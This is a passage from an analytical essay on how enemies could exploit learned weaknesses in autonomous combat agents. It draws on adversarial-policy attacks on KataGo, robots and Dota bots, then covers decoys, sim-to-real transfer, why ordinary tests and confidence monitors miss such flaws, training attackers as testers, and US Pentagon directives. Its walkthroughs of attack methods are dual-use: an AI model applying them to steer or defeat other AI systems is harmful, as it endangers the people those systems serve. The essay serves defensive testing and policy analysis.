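An enemy might steal the software from a developer, a supplier or an allied buyer, or recover a weapon that crashed. The directive requires appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms, which could make it hard to read a network out of a captured chip. But the robot attack used only the victim's responses, not its weights. An enemy could put a captured unit on a test bench, feed it simulated sensor signals and record what it does. If the unit ran only in real time, the practice would take those 319 days on one unit, or about a month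 on ten. These figures assume the same amount of practice as in Go, and attacking a combat agent might take far more or far less.

Without a captured unit, the enemy could train its own agent for the same job and look for weaknesses that the two share. In Go, the trained adversary won only a few percent of its games against programs it had not practised on, but people who had learned its strategy beat several of those programs, including closed ones. That makes a shared weakness plausible for agents trained in similar ways. Two countries' combat agents may share fewer weaknesses than Go programs, which all play the same game, because they would have trained in different simulators with different aircraft and rewards.

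An enemy could also look for weaknesses just by watching the weapon fight. That gives too few trials to train a network, but people need fewer. A Dota professional exploited a hole in OpenAI's bot within days, and visitors to one event found several more in about a thousand games. Having few trials to learn from is therefore a serious obstacle for an enemy facing a weapon that fights rarely, but less of one against a fleet of a thousand drones in a long war. Even many games don't guarantee discovery. People played against KataGo for about three years without any known case of someone exploiting its weakness with ring-shaped groups.

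### Manoeuvres an enemy can afford

When the ring attack fails, the adversary loses a game of Go, sometimes by more than 200 points. In the air, the equivalent failure might leave a pilot flying slowly and predictably in front of a weapon that was supposed to malfunction. Few pilots would try it because it worked in a simulation. Limits on speed, turning and fuel also keep an aircraft from reaching many of the situations that would confuse a policy.

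Uncrewed decoys change this calculation because, if they are cheap enough, the enemy could afford a trick that usually fails. Suppose a decoy costs 1 unit, the weapon it faces costs 30, and the trick works one time in five. The enemy then spends an average of 5 units for each weapon it defeats.

The risk also depends on what the enemy needs to achieve. The robot adversaries did best in roles that win by default. A supply convoy trying to get past an armed drone has a similar role, since it succeeds if the drone attacks a decoy or never fires. An enemy fighter trying to shoot the drone down has a harder task, because it must hit the drone as well as confuse it. In the ring attack, a trained adversary did carry out a long and difficult plan, but it learned that plan in a perfect simulator.

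### From the simulator to the real weapon

A combat agent trained in simulation would keep its network's faults when fielded in a real aircraft. But its inputs would come from real sensors, with errors and delays, and the aircraft would respond differently to commands. The Go attacks provide no evidence on whether an exploit would survive these changes, because a Go program sees the same board in training and in a match.

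An exploit that depends on precise values would probably fail, since rounding differences of about one part in a million changed the result of some of PHANG-MAN's simulated fights. An exploit that depends on the broad shape of a situation, as the ring attack does, has a better chance. An attacker can favour such exploits by training in many versions of the simulator with slightly different delays, sensor errors and flight characteristics, so that only tricks that work in most of them earn a reward. Gleave and colleagues mention earlier work that varied quantities such as friction to make learned policies more robust, and the same technique could do this for an adversary.

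Noisy and partial information should also make an attack less reliable. The robot adversaries could change their victims' input almost directly. In air combat, by contrast, radar and long-range missiles have increased the distance between opponents and made information as critical as flight performance, as Pierron and Lahire describe. At such distances, a weapon may have little information about its enemy beyond an estimated position and speed, which leaves the enemy fewer inputs to manipulate.

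However, the enemy also has more ways to choose what the weapon observes, since it decides when to switch on its radar, launch decoys or jam a signal. Hidden information is also one of the conditions that Balduzzi and colleagues associated with cycles. Sensor noise probably rules out the most delicate exploits and leaves the coarse ones, but no published experiment has measured either effect.

### Hand-written limits and human supervisors

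A weapon has other parts besides its network, and some of them could block certain attacks. A hand-written layer that turns the network's chosen manoeuvres into safe control movements might have kept the humanoid robots on their feet. It would not have helped KataGo, because KataGo's moves were all legal and its mistake was strategic. Similarly, a filter that prevents an aircraft from stalling will not stop it from turning safely towards the wrong target.

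Hand-written tactical rules could catch more, but they also add weaknesses. The learned dogfighting agent of 2024 won partly by exploiting a rule that kept its opponent from flying too low. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early blocked one adversary's attack but gave another a way to win.

A human supervisor is a stronger safeguard when there is time to intervene. The directive describes operator-supervised weapons as ones whose operators can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. An amateur watching the board could have saved KataGo's ring in almost every lost game. KataGo's estimate of its chances would not have helped, because it usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. A weapon's supervisor might likewise get no warning from a screen that mainly shows the weapon's confidence.

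The operator also needs time to understand what is going wrong. A drone that circles for an hour before it attacks a vehicle leaves plenty of time. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, two aircraft flying head on could cross the whole firing zone in less than two seconds, which is too fast for anyone to work out the problem.

Armed forces may also reduce the role of human supervisors. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and it allows that the speed of future warfare may require full autonomy. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If that is accurate,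 the objection from human control is strong for current American weapons but will weaken if the military adopts the systems the doctrine foresees.

### What one failure costs

When a drone loses a fight it should have won, its owner loses one drone, and armed forces plan for such losses. A weapon that attacks the wrong people is much more serious, and an enemy might want to provoke that. The game experiments provide little evidence about this risk because their adversaries only tried to win or to make the victim lose. The closest experiment is the 2023 attack by Simin Li and colleagues, in which a hostile team member learned to draw its teammates towards actions the attacker had chosen.

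Even an ordinary defeat does more harm if the enemy can repeat it. Every copy of a frozen policy has the same habits and mistakes, whereas human pilots differ even when they trained at the same school. A trick that works against one drone should work against the whole fleet until its owner repairs the policy, and the enemy can hold it back for an important battle. The damage is smaller if the drones fight alongside crewed aircraft and other weapons that do not share the flaw.

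### Why ordinary tests would miss the weakness

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a weapon fails whenever it meets one particular situation, and that ordinary opponents bring the situation about once in a million engagements. Its developers test it in 10,000 engagements, against human pilots and scripted opponents who behave ordinarily. The chance that the weakness appears at least once is

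$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the developers would need about three million engagements.

Suppose an enemy has found the weakness in a copy of the agent and can bring about the situation that triggers it in nine engagements out of ten. In a war with 200 engagements, the enemy can expect 180 wins from this weakness, while ordinary opponents could expect only 0.0002.

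The weapon is identical in both cases, and only its opponents differ. If *s* stands for a situation, the failure rate is

$$f = \sum_s d(s)\, w(s)$$

where *d(s)* is the share of engagements in which the opponents bring situation *s* about, and *w(s)* is the chance that the weapon fails in it. Testing measures *f* for the testers' own *d*. An enemy cannot change *w*, but it can move *d* towards the situations where *w* is high.

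A clean test record therefore limits the likely failure rate only against opponents that behave like the ones in the tests. After 10,000 engagements without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate against such opponents is below about 3 in 10,000. The weapon in the example meets that limit and still loses to the enemy nine times out of ten.

Part of this happened in Go, where dangerous rings are rare in natural games, but the adversary built or nearly built one even in the lost games that the expert studied. Not every rare weakness is so easy to reach. A policy might fail only when a sensor breaks in heavy rain, which no enemy can arrange. The example shows how much testing can miss if a policy has a weakness that an enemy can steer it into, but it is not evidence that a particular weapon has one.

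### Trained attackers as testers

Testers can search for the weakness instead of waiting for it to turn up. They freeze the policy, train attackers against it in a simulator, and study the ones that beat it, as Gleave recommended for safety-critical policies. A mathematical proof that the policy never fails would be better, but Gleave and colleagues considered the available verification methods practical only in simple environments.

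A developer attacking its own agent has advantages over a real enemy. It owns the weights, the original simulator and the weapon, and it can run as many engagements as it can pay for. If an attacker with these advantages finds nothing, an enemy with only a rough copy should usually do no better. Testers can also teach people any trick the attacker finds, as Pelrine taught himself the ring attack, and have pilots or drones try it on the real system. That would show which exploits work outside the simulator.

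When an attacker wins, developers get an example they can replay and use to fix the agent. They then need to test the fixed agent against a new attacker, since the repaired robot runner beat its old adversary but lost to a new one.

It is harder to interpret a failed attack. Suppose, again only for illustration, that testers think there is a 50% chance that the policy has a weakness within an enemy's reach, and that one training run would find such a weakness 70% of the time. If the run finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists falls to

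$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5} \approx 0.23$$

Three independent failed runs would reduce it to less than 3%. But the runs may not be independent. An attacker that started from a copy of KataGo made no progress in 50 million training steps, and ten more runs from the same starting point might have failed for the same reason. Three failures with a shared cause provide little more evidence than one. Testers should therefore vary the starting networks, the rewards and the training algorithms. They should also keep training well after progress seems to stop, because the original Go adversary stalled for a few hundred GPU-days before it began to beat KataGo playing with heavy search.

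The amount of computation also matters. The successful attacks on KataGo used between 0.13% of the victim's training computation, for the pass attack, and 26%, for the last adversary of the nine-round experiment. A test that uses 5% is weak evidence about what an enemy government willing to use 100% could find. Testers can report only that particular methods, with particular access and a particular amount of computation, did not find a weakness.

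### What US policy requires

The Pentagon comes close to requiring such tests. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive called for testing to ensure that weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" instead, and describes the adversaries as "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre (2023), director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing could have ensured that KataGo had no exploitable weakness.

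The added phrase could be read in two ways. A tester might take "realistic" to exclude an aircraft that behaves as no sensible pilot would, which would rule out the kind of opponent that beat the robots and KataGo. "Practicable" suggests the better criterion of whether an enemy could carry out the manoeuvre and accept the consequences.

Other passages of the directive are more relevant, including requirements that weapons with AI be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" and that testing include an analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour. The directive's definition of failure covers decoys, other enemy countermeasures and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so a defeat like KataGo's would count as one. But the directive does not specify that anyone should train an opponent against the weapon. It leaves test standards to officials such as the Director of Operational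 Test and Evaluation, whose detailed guidance may go further. On the directive's wording alone, a developer could test a weapon against skilled pilots and good scripts and argue that it had complied. Such tests could miss a weakness, since Meijer's network defender did well against scripts but much worse against a trained attacker.

The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a learned network defender. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need approval from senior officials if they fire only at objects such as missiles, not at people. Supervisors of these weapons often have the least time to intervene, although the testing requirements still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

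The 2023 text may no longer be current. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and a limited search found no published replacement. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls for fielded systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, without specifying how to test for robustness. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thought the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

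People disagree about which weapons the rules should cover. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions should be updated, not replaced. The definitions affect testing because a weapon that counts as semi-autonomous does not need the senior review.

The Pentagon also wants to move faster. On 30 September 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a step towards a separate command for autonomous warfare. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the office in charge will try out a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Rapid testing can still include trained attackers, since a simulator can run day and night, but a search that stops early is more likely to miss weaknesses.

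All of these are American rules. NATO and individual allies issue their own guidance, which may treat trained opponents differently.

### Secrecy, updates and narrower authority

Testing will not find every weakness, so an owner also has reason to make the remaining ones harder to use. The obvious way is to keep the agent secret, which denies the enemy practice against it, the scarcest thing an attacker needs. But a single theft or crash can end that secrecy, and the closed Go programs FineArt and Golaxy shared a weakness that people had learned about from an open program. Secrecy also keeps out independent testers, who found KataGo's weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them for other purposes.

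Changing the policy regularly gives the enemy less time to use what it has learned. Adversaries trained against one version of KataGo usually did worse against others, so an owner might also install different policies on different weapons. These policies would have to differ fundamentally, since even the Go program built on a transformer misjudged rings. Each additional policy also needs its own testing, which is already the slow part.

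A weapon can have a fallback mode, such as returning to base when something looks wrong, but it is hard to recognise when to use it. The robots' internal activations looked unusual against their adversary, but also against some opponents they handled well, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was close to 100% while it was losing. A trigger based on outside facts, such as the loss of several nearby drones in the same way, would be harder to fool. An enemy that learned the trigger could still set it off to make the weapons retreat.

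Narrowing a weapon's authority limits the damage an attack can do, even if nobody has found the weakness beforehand. The 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and to stop or ask an operator if it can't. Scharre notes that the limit on area was new. A drone that may attack only radar vehicles, in a set area for the next half hour, cannot hit a school elsewhere, however badly an enemy confuses it. The enemy can still defeat it within those limits. Each restriction also gives up some of the speed and independence that made the weapon worth buying. In the directive's definition of failure, reducing risk means bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, so the safest weapon is not the goal.
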